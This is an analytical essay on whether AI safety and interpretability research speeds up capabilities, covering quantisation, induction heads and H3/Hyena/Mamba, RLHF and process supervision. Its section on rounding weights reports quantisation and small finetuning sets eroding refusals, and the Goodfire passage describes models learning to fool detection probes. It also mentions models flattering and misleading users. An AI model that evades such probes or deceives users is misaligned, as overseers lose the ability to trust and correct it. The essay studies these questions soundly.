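*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA's paper on 4-bit training, says more efficient training is essential for a next generation of "even more capable LLMs". But this stated purpose doesn't show how much of the saving NVIDIA's customers put into larger models.

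The best evidence on that is about prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of language models from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what each model cost to run on three tests. For models that offered the best score for their price, they estimated how fast the cost of a given score was falling:

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
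|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A figure below 1 would mean prices rose, so the data on software repairs are consistent with no progress. Some of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware and stiffer competition. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three a year to technical improvements other than hardware. Quantisation is one of these, but they don't estimate its share.

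Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as computation gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold but the newest model uses a hundred times as much, each test costs ten times as much to run. The newest models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that demand for larger models and longer reasoning offset the savings per token, and sometimes exceeded them.

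Slack appears to be getting used up, at least at the top of the market. But anyone content with last year's capability did save money. On the maths test, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. On the science questions, however, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending. Few models held a record, so the estimate for the most advanced models rests on very little data.

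Training computation has grown too. By a standard estimate of six operations per token for each parameter in use, DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion parameters in use, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. V4-Pro, with 49 billion in use and 33 trillion tokens, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, nearly three times as many. But DeepSeek introduced 4-bit weights only after the main stage of V4's training, so they didn't lower the cost of that stage. The prospect of low running costs may have made a larger model more attractive to train, but that effect would be indirect.

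None of this shows that efficiency caused the growth, because investment rose as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. If a company's budget triples while its computing becomes twice as efficient, it can do six times as much, but it could have done three times as much without the efficiency gain. Efficiency deserves more of the credit if it also attracted some of the investors, and less if the company would otherwise have borrowed more to reach the same target. Economists face the same difficulty in measuring the rebound effect, the part of an efficiency saving that people lose by using more.

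AI companies are more likely to spend an efficiency gain when its benefit depends on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* discusses an estimate that training became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A company can't save such a gain by keeping its models small, because a small model gets little of it. Quantisation depends less on scale, since a model of almost any size takes up less memory at 4 bits.

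### What rounding does to safety behaviour

Quantisation may also affect safety directly, whatever the developer does with the memory. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that rounding the weights, or disturbing them in other ordinary ways, may be enough to weaken that behaviour. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that quantisation usually makes models less safe and worse at following instructions. But compression sometimes makes a model more likely to refuse, and some 4-bit versions have been as trustworthy as the original or more so. More refusal isn't always an improvement, because the model may also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

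The usual measure of safety is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Some quantisation methods also retrain the model on examples, and these can do further damage, so *Q-resafe* (2025) tests methods with and without retraining. One of its retraining sets has only ten examples, which contain nothing openly harmful but teach the model to put obedience first.

Developers could miss such damage if they check only whether the smaller model is still capable. NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit and 8-bit training reports scores for knowledge, maths, coding, languages and common sense, none of which would reveal a change in refusals. Developers could also miss the damage if they test the 16-bit model and then release a 4-bit copy. DeepSeek reduces the risk for V4 by letting the model adapt to 4-bit weights during later training, instead of rounding the weights after training ends. A developer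 can also use some of the saved memory to repeat the safety tests on the version it releases.

### Efficiency research is not safety research

As with gradient flow, one objection is that the researchers were not trying to make AI safer. Dettmers and colleagues wanted to fit large models into less memory. If developers used either kind of result to improve performance, they used an efficiency gain as intended, and no safety gain was lost.

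Defenders of the argument can reply that anyone can use real understanding, whatever the motive behind it. The work on outliers supports them, because an interpretability researcher might have run the same experiment out of concern for safety, and engineers could have used the results to save just as much memory.

What this reply describes could happen, but the reply doesn't establish how often it does. Dettmers and colleagues studied outliers because these stood in the way of a saving, so solving the problem naturally produced one. Safety researchers choose different questions. If they find the activity inside a model that accompanies lying, engineers can use it to catch lies, or perhaps to train a more honest model, but it won't help them fit the model into half the memory. The two technical examples are therefore decent evidence that developers use engineering margin once they have it,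 but weak evidence that safety research supplies much of it. To show that it does, defenders of the argument need cases where people trying to understand or control a model found a way to make it cheaper or more capable.

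## Interpretability findings that reach model design

Induction heads are the best-known example of a finding from partly safety-minded research that engineers later used to design new networks. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described them in 2022 as part of work to explain how language models function internally. Within a year, researchers looking for an alternative to the transformer that needed less compute were using the finding to test new designs.

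### What an induction head does

An induction head is an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose a model has read these six tokens:

Ada Quill phoned Tom . Ada

The next token is probably "Quill". If the name is invented, the model can't have memorised it during training, so it has to get the surname from the text. It does this in three steps:

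1. In an early layer, an attention head gives each token a record of the token before it. "Quill" now carries the record "after Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" looks for a token with the record "after Ada", and finds "Quill".
3. The head copies "Quill" forward, which makes the model more likely to write it next.

Copying and pattern-matching are simple forms of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new pattern from the prompt without further training. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of this ability in transformers. Amodei recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that copying and pattern-matching were among the first mechanisms Anthropic found in language models.

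### H3 and Hyena

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by carrying a summary of fixed size, called the state, from one token to the next:

new state = A × old state + B × current token

A sets how much of the old summary to keep, and B sets how much of the new token to add. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary may have lost a detail by the time the model needs it.

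State space models were worse at language than transformers, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks to find out why. In the induction task, a model reads 30 tokens, including a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall it must remember several pairs, so that after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the answer is 2. The table gives the scores of two-layer networks on these tasks, along with the perplexity of larger networks of the same designs on ordinary web text:

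| Design | Induction | Associative recall | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 adds a short memory and some multiplications. Suppose "3" follows "a" in the text. One state space layer shifts its contents along by one place at every token, so when the model reaches "3" it still has a record of the preceding "a". A multiplication then passes the "3" to a second layer, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "3". The result is much like an induction head's, but the model never compares every pair of tokens.

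H3 alone was still slightly worse than a transformer. An H3 hybrid with two attention layers did better than either, with a perplexity of 19.6. But the older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8 when Fu and colleagues gave it two attention layers as well, so the changes inspired by the two tasks made hardly any difference once the network had some attention.

The researchers built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, with the largest gain on the longest prompts. Most of this speedup comes from the fixed-size state, which earlier state space models already had.

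Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 and made the tests harder. They cite several interpretability papers, including the work on induction heads. Their tasks include recall, counting and simple arithmetic. When they lengthened the recall task to 131,000 tokens, their Hyena network answered 97.2% of questions correctly and H3 answered 0.6%. They also found that the designs that did best on the small tasks also did best on ordinary text. If that holds generally, engineers can use such tasks to reject a bad design before paying to train a large model.

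Hyena needed about 20% less training computation to match a transformer with 355 million parameters. In a smaller comparison, the reduction was below 1%. Hyena was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but slower on short texts.

### Whether larger models use them

Neither design replaced the transformer. *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023), from Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind H3, compared attention with the family of designs that includes H3 and Hyena. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled information from earlier in the text better than a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on one of the newer designs. The newer designs' success on the small tasks had not carried over to recall in realistic text.

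*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, identifies the remaining limitation as time invariance. A and B are the same for every token, so the network can't store a name and skip a comma. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, makes both depend on the current token. When A is close to 1 and B is close to 0, the state barely changes, so the network in effect skips the token. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena, and the Mamba paper again uses an induction task.

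According to Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, Mamba trains as efficiently as a modern transformer and is much cheaper to run. He had earlier argued that advances inspired by interpretability were extremely unlikely to improve the leading models, and he thought Mamba substantially weakened that argument. But he gave interpretability little of the credit for Mamba, because researchers had been studying how models perform toy tasks long before anyone described induction heads. Fu and colleagues trace one such task, associative recall, to a 2016 paper.

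*Mamba: The Easy Way* noted in February 2024 that almost every well-known language model was a transformer. Mamba-2 followed later that year, and *Mamba-3 Part 1* says it was more widely adopted because it trained two to eight times faster. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, including Ultra, now combine Mamba layers with attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those contain anything similar.

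### The dispute over publishing

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. "Externalities" here means side effects on capabilities. The post quotes an acknowledgement in the Hyena paper that the work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of transformers, though the paper's April 2023 draft has no such line. The post's author did not expect H3 or Hyena to bring powerful AI much closer, but saw the case as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, while admitting that secrecy would have major downsides.

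Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan had already asked the question in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They recommend showing findings with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. In the case of H3, interpretability gave capabilities researchers an idea. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect good interpretability tools to speed up capabilities experiments. An engineer who can see which part of a network causes a wrong answer doesn't have to train ten variants to find out. A good debugging tool helps with almost any kind of engineering, and its inventors can't restrict it to safety.

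In the comments, James Payor argued that interpretability research tries to gain slack, but "capabilities research consumes available 'slack' as fuel until none is left". He gave gradient flow and quantisation as examples, but admitted they weren't great. Induction heads are a better example because the original research on them had a safety motive.

Another commenter thinks that capabilities and alignment belong to "one tech tree", so understanding a network better helps people align it and improve it in roughly equal proportion. On this view, interpretability has done little for capabilities only because it is still bad at explaining networks. A tool good enough to let someone rewrite a game-playing network by hand would help greatly with both alignment and capabilities. Interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far would then be very weak evidence about what happens when it succeeds.

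Supporters of publication reply that tools improve through use. One commenter quotes the blogger 1a3orn, who compares interpretability software to early cars, which became good through thousands of small changes. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if, by then, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wants interpretability to become a large academic field, which secrecy would make harder to build. He adds that a capabilities researcher who switches to interpretability has stopped doing work that was probably worse.

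One reply to the H3 case study argues that capabilities researchers will use most findings first, because their work is easier than safety work and employs more people. Another commenter points out that this doesn't follow. One more way to improve a model may add little when many already exist, whereas the first workable way to align one could be enormously valuable.

Chris Olah, who helped found the field and leads interpretability research at Anthropic, gave an earlier reply in 2019. He argued that designing better networks by understanding their parts has to compete with trial and error and with automated searches over designs, both of which work very well. In his view, interpretability would have to improve a lot before it could compete, and it would produce significant benefits for safety long before then. Soares's "catch-up mode" assumes instead that interpretability would improve network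 design before it produced those benefits.

Olah also offered the best counterexample he knew, from networks that generate images. Many of these networks enlarge a small picture by having each pixel contribute to a patch of the larger one. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap unevenly. Pixels along a row alternate between receiving one contribution and two, which leaves a faint checkerboard pattern. Once researchers understood this, they could remove the pattern by enlarging the picture first and processing it afterwards. Olah found it striking that this change did more to make the network do what people intended than to improve its results on any standard benchmark.

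A commenter objected that explanations also help people who work by trial and error, because they read why the current network works, try fewer bad ideas, and soon have a better network that nobody understands. H3 and Hyena, which came three years later, fit this description fairly well. But Olah had said he would be more cautious if interpretability seemed to be speeding up capabilities at the time, so his view allowed for such evidence.

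### Theory and steering the training process

Future findings could matter more than H3. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, works on singular learning theory, which tries to explain how structure forms inside a learning system. He says the theory is not yet a theory of deep learning, but that a better one might improve scaling exponents, which describe how quickly a model's error falls as training computation grows.

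Suppose the error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, and a new theory improves the exponent to −0.06. (Both exponents are made up, and the error at the starting amount of computation is the same in both cases.) At 1,000 times the starting computation, the improvement reduces error by the same amount as using 4 times the computation would. At a million times the starting computation, it is equivalent to using 16 times the computation. As with other gains that depend on scale, a company would have to build bigger models to get the full benefit.

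Murfet accepts the risk that better theory could advance capabilities. He notes that people built steam engines without thermodynamics but probably needed it to build rockets. If AI is at the steam-engine stage, and trial and error will stall before AI matches people across most tasks, better theory could do harm by helping AI reach that level. He thinks the field already knows enough to build such AI but not to align it, so withholding theory would give up the safety benefit without preventing the danger.

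Some interpretability researchers now openly aim to improve models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes improving how models are trained and run among the field's goals. The paper has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and safety organisations. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially where customers need explanations of decisions, and tells competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability themselves. Competition could therefore lead companies to fund more safety research, though they would presumably favour work with commercial uses.

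The interpretability company Goodfire has gone furthest, with a programme called intentional design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of training a model on maths problems solved by someone talking like a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both maths and pirate talk. Goodfire works out how a training example would change the network, then uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into parts people can label, to see which parts the change would strengthen. Developers could then keep the maths and leave out the pirate talk.

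Deleting the pirate part of the change doesn't work, because the model learns the habit in another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this, and expects them to let developers train models with written feedback, which contains far more information than a score. It predicts "a dramatically better return to scale" but gives no measurements. If the prediction is right, developers could use less data to teach a model either honesty or chemistry.

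This brings intentional design closer to Soares's argument than H3 is. H3's designers took an idea from research that had other aims, while Goodfire wants a single method to make models both better aligned and cheaper to train. The essay responds to three objections:

- **The model may learn to fool the detector.** Goodfire trains models to invent fewer facts by using a probe, a small detector that reads a network's internal activity. If training rewards the model for keeping the probe quiet, the model might hide the activity and go on inventing facts. Goodfire accepts that simple versions fail this way. It runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose internal activity training can't rearrange. In its own tests this worked over billions of tokens, and the probe could still detect invented facts in the trained model.
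- **Training may spoil the test.** If developers train a model with the same interpretability tools that they later use to examine it, a clean result may mean only that the model has learned to pass. Goodfire suggests using cheap tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. But it concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks store information, so a model that escapes one may escape others.
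- **AI systems could use the method to improve themselves.** Goodfire says it doesn't want this and isn't trying to build a general superintelligence. Its intentions can't bind other developers, though, and it expects to publish much of its work.

### How much progress came this way

The figures reported in H3 and Hyena give a rough upper estimate of their effect on progress. If every developer had adopted Hyena and its 20% saving held for the largest models, the same budget would cover 1.25 times as much training. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly gain to technical improvements other than hardware. At that rate, a 1.25-fold gain takes about two and a half months, and a gain equal to H3's best speedup, 2.4 times, takes nearly ten. The comparison is loose because Hyena's figure is for training and the yearly rate is for running costs.

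Interpretability also deserves only part of the credit. If it accounted for a tenth of the larger gain, it brought progress forward by about one month in the almost four years since H3 appeared, or roughly 2%. The tenth is a guess, and a total speedup of anything from zero to a few per cent would fit the known cases. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post also had only rough estimates. One guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and another doubted that even a very influential writer on AI had accounted for 1% of it.

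The evidence is weak in both directions. Designers who cite a finding might have reached the same design without it, but engineers at AI companies may use interpretability tools every day without publishing anything about it. A single important finding could also outweigh dozens of minor ones, so a few years of small effects are a poor guide to the next few years.

A wider definition of interpretability would raise the estimate. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts counts studies of outlier values and of attention sinks (models' tendency to direct attention to the first word of a text) as interpretability, and says they led to many fundamental improvements. The researchers who studied outliers made models cheaper to run, but they were not doing safety research.

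Even 2% could be a large loss if interpretability has done little for safety. The commenter who raised the size of the two fields in reply to the H3 case study could name only one new alignment method that came from interpretability: steering a model by adding numbers to its internal activity. Other commenters added a few more. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Nobody has measured how much such audits reduce the risk from real systems, so the offset fraction could be close to zero or above 1.

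## Alignment methods that also made models more useful

Alignment research has changed commercial AI far more visibly than interpretability has. Its best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers worried about the long-term dangers of AI did much of the early work on it. According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay from the company AE Studio, all the major AI laboratories now use RLHF.

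### How RLHF works

A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, since web pages often list several together. RLHF teaches it to answer in three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People do this for thousands of requests.
2. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)). With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. If the person in fact chose the other answer, training narrows the gap.
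3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The third step can go wrong, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. The language model may find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from how it wrote before:

training target = score − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

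Suppose β is 0.5 and the model has become 20 times as likely to write an answer that scores 3. The penalty is 0.5 × ln 20, or about 1.5, which lowers that answer's score to about 1.5. An answer that scores 2 and whose likelihood hasn't changed keeps its full score, so training favours it.

The reward model also saves a lot of labour. In an early version that Christiano, Amodei and others published in 2017, people judged less than 1% of what the system did in video games and simulated robot tasks. OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

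A model with 135 times fewer parameters costs far less to run, but the gain in engineering margin may be smaller than that result suggests. The people comparing answers judged how well each one served the request, and the small model knew less than the large one. InstructGPT had also learned from example answers that people wrote for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### From RLHF to ChatGPT and investment

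Critics of RLHF claim that it led to ChatGPT, that ChatGPT brought in money, and that the money sped up capabilities work. Some links in this chain have much better support than others:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers developed RLHF for language models | Accounts by the researchers | Documented |
| ChatGPT used RLHF | Account from a member of the team | Documented |
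| ChatGPT quickly became popular | Estimate of 100 million monthly users after two months | Documented |
| RLHF caused much of that success | Comparisons with other models | Disputed |
| The success drew in investment | Google's change of strategy | Documented, but the amount is a guess |
| The investment sped up capabilities work | Personal estimates | Guesswork |

*What just happened?*, a 2026 history by a former OpenAI employee, gives the most detail on the early links between alignment research and more useful models. ChatGPT's direct predecessor was WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some alignment researchers worked on it because they expected a model that could look things up to be more honest. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web", because ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

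The history also describes a route to faster capabilities that does not depend on ChatGPT. Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for larger language models partly because people could not have a meaningful conversation about human values with a weak one. Geoffrey Irving, who led early work there on RLHF for language models, recalls that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and decided to make the models stronger. These researchers needed a more capable system to study alignment; they had not freed up any slack.

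Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, has defended the research in the most detail. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argues that the method had little effect on AI companies' profits at the time. He says a company could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. In the comments, he says he is more persuaded by the criticism that people concerned with safety helped to train large language models in the first place.

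Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was built for conversation and was easy for anyone to try. He believed the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 gives a partial test of whether RLHF makes models more useful than imitation does. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating highly rated answers, while text-davinci-003 used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. A commenter who had tried both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT found ChatGPT far better at dialogue. But OpenAI may also have trained the two davinci models on different data, so even a large difference between them would not show that RLHF was the cause.

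Microsoft apparently trained its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, without RLHF, and in early 2023 it gave users some unhinged answers. Habryka called it economically unviable and took this as evidence that imitation is a poor substitute for RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. A third guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

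The effect on investment is even harder to isolate. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Google's leaders agreed to pool their computing power for one giant model only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. This would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that range once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting, but they still disagreed about how much time it cost:

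- Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.
- Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go into advanced AI more directly than most AI investment does. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so its share would be at least four to eight weeks.

In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He was judging his own work, but the estimate from his critic, Habryka, was small too, only weeks. Habryka also worried about effects other than timing. With Google and Microsoft competing hard, he expected more companies to enter the field and regulation to become more difficult.

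### Whether earlier progress does more harm

Christiano also argued that RLHF had benefits that could outweigh a small acceleration. He wanted it to be a first step towards methods in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. Researchers could not build those methods, or find out how they fail, until training on human judgements worked at all.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have done much good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm, so his defence depends on safety research gaining more from an early start than capabilities work did. He conceded that he had expected the more advanced methods to start working on models about 100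 times smaller than they needed, so much of the follow-up research could have waited.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the claim that someone else would soon have done the same work. It points out that few researchers work at the leading edge of AI and that they felt little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so good ideas could go unused for years. It also argues that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused theirs this way.

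Conjecture also argues that small early gains compound, so if AI progress is exponential, a slight push now could bring dangerous systems much closer. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that exponential growth has no such effect on dates. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 10% overnight saves about 50 days of ordinary progress. Every later milestone then arrives about 50 days sooner, whether the discovery comes one year before it or ten. The absolute gap in capabilities does widen, as Conjecture says, but this doesn't bring the milestones any closer.

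Another commenter noted that the claim might hold if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to capabilities, as it might if AI systems did more and more of the research. A 10% gain then removes one eleventh of the time left before runaway growth. That is about 11 months if the gain comes ten years beforehand, but only about a month if it comes one year beforehand. So Conjecture's conclusion could be correct even though its graph does not support it.

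The two sides also disagree about overhangs, which are possible improvements that nobody has made yet but that developers could make quickly once they tried. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. Conjecture answered that using up an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. Its example was getting a model to write out its reasoning, which it thought a small group of hobbyists had known about for years before companies took it up.

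Christiano replied in the comments that he doubted companies had learned the idea from hobbyists. He thought it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. He also gave an example of how an early product might do less harm than it seems. If AI looks a year more advanced than it otherwise would, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building chips and training researchers also take time. Later progress would be slower than it otherwise would have been, which would make up for half of the lost year.

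He also thinks that a year close to the danger is worth more, since researchers can then study the systems that actually pose it. If it is worth twice as much, the half year regained makes up for the year lost:

net effect = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

The result depends heavily on both guesses. If the world gets back only a quarter of a year, the net effect is 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5, so half the loss remains. Christiano thought faster progress had probably become harmful overall around the time of GPT-3, which came out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but put it at GPT-2.

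There is a little evidence on whether faster progress now means slower progress later. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological trends, described preliminary work on past advances in AI and other technologies, in which a large advance did not seem to slow progress afterwards. The data were limited and the group did no rigorous statistics, but the finding counts against Christiano's half year. His argument also needs something else to limit progress later. *What just happened?* objects that people concerned about safety have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, so little is left that could limit progress.

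Even if none of the lost time is regained, the side effects could be small compared with the benefits of safety research. A commenter on Conjecture's essay estimated that the harm from faster capabilities is typically 1 to 10% of the value of safety work (an offset fraction of 0.01 to 0.1), and probably nearer 1%. That estimate is for safety research in general, and the figure for RLHF could be much higher because few other safety methods have contributed to such a popular product.

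### Process supervision

In process supervision, the developer rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so a teacher would catch the mistake only by checking the steps. Alignment researchers hoped that rewarding sound steps would make models reason in ways that people can follow and approve of, and would reduce the models' incentive to reach good results by bad means.

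*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared two ways of training a reward model to score solutions to competition maths problems. One reward model learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions, and the other learned only from final answers. For each new problem, a language model wrote many solutions and each reward model chose one. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, against 72% for the one trained on final answers. The paper described this as a negative alignment tax, because the method that seemed safer also performed better.

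A year later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treats o1 as the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step improves both alignment and capabilities. But OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training for outsiders to check whether the company rewarded individual steps.

DeepSeek was more open about its own reasoning model. The DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025) describes training that mainly rewarded correct final answers, and it lists process supervision among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek gives three reasons:

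- Outside tasks such as maths, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
- Automatic labelling of steps worked poorly, and labelling by hand would not scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes extra computation.

DeepSeek did find that such reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions, which is how OpenAI had used them in 2023, so the two results are compatible. Process supervision had a negative tax when used to choose solutions, but using it to train a model on a large scale took too much computation. R1 shows that developers can build a strong reasoning model without process supervision, though OpenAI's work may still have influenced others by showing how much they could gain from checking a model's reasoning.

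If R1 is typical, process supervision sped up the development of reasoning models very little. But companies that reward only final answers give up its safety benefit. A negative alignment tax measured in one experiment can turn positive when engineers find a more efficient way to get the same performance.

### The case for negative alignment taxes

Some researchers think it is an advantage when alignment research also improves capabilities. AE Studio argues in an essay that the commercial pull towards more capable AI is too strong to resist, so the best alignment methods are ones that companies need to compete. Even companies that care little about safety would then adopt them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has made a similar case. When AE Studio surveyed over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance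 capabilities.

A calculation shows why adoption matters. Suppose one method would cut the risk by 5 percentage points if everyone used it, but it is costly, and the developers who accept it account for only a fifth of the risk, so it cuts the risk by 1 point. A second method would cut the risk by only 2 points, but it makes models more useful and everyone adopts it. The second method is better as long as its side effects on capabilities add less than 1 point of risk, which means an offset fraction below 0.5.

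RLHF is AE Studio's main example. The essay quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic found that alignment training reduced the capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. AE Studio also says that RLHF makes the outputs of leading models less toxic and dangerous, but calls the method imperfect and doubts it will work for much more advanced systems.

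One commenter on the essay argues that companies could separate the two things RLHF usually rewards, helpfulness and harmlessness. If a company told the people who compare answers to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably become even more useful, since users often complain about refusals. On this view, harmlessness has a positive alignment tax, meaning it makes the model less useful, and companies accept this because they also want a product that does not embarrass them. AE Studio replies that refusals are a small part of what RLHF changes when it turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

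Another commenter points out that "alignment tax" can mean the average usefulness lost to alignment work, or how much harder it is to build a safe advanced AI than a dangerous one. The first can be negative while the second stays positive. For example, RLHF could make every current chatbot more pleasant and more useful, and the easiest way to build an extremely powerful system could still be a dangerous one. AE Studio accepts the distinction and says it hopes for methods that make safe systems easier to build than dangerous ones, but that robust methods of this kind do not yet exist.

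Commercial success can also make it hard to tell which work is alignment research. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that the field seems to be solving the old problem of building a product that people will pay for. *What just happened?* argues that OpenAI's papers on RLHF differ little from what a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have written. AE Studio itself warns about companies that describe capability gains as safety work. Adoption by every company is weak evidence that a method improves safety, because companies would adopt a purely commercial improvement just as readily.

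### Speeding up the abilities that alignment research needs

A more recent proposal is to improve AI systems' ability to do safety research. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI to be able to automate safety work earlier relative to when it becomes dangerous. This strategy is often called differential acceleration, because the aim is to speed up one kind of ability more than others.

Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level in 24 months but won't be able to automate safety research for 36, leaving a dangerous gap of 12 months. If researchers bring automated safety research forward by 14 months and the dangerous level forward by only 4, the first will arrive in 22 months and the second in 20, so the gap will shrink to 2 months. But projects that don't use the automated research will lose 4 of their 24 months.

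Critics of the strategy doubt that anyone can separate the two dates neatly, because AI research in general needs many of the same abilities. Training a model in one skill can also improve others. Models trained on logic puzzles, for instance, have improved on unrelated maths tests. Training a model to do philosophy might likewise teach it to choose better experiments for building a stronger model. If the dangerous abilities in the example also arrived 14 months sooner, the gap would still be 12 months, and everyone would have less time to prepare.

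A 2026 critique adds that the main obstacle to handing safety research over to an AI system may be trust rather than ability, since current models still flatter users and sometimes mislead them. More capable models will probably become better at research anyway, but their honesty may not improve in the same way. Wei Dai has proposed improving AI systems' strategic judgement so that they could help people arrange a pause, but admits that a misaligned system could use the same skill to take over.

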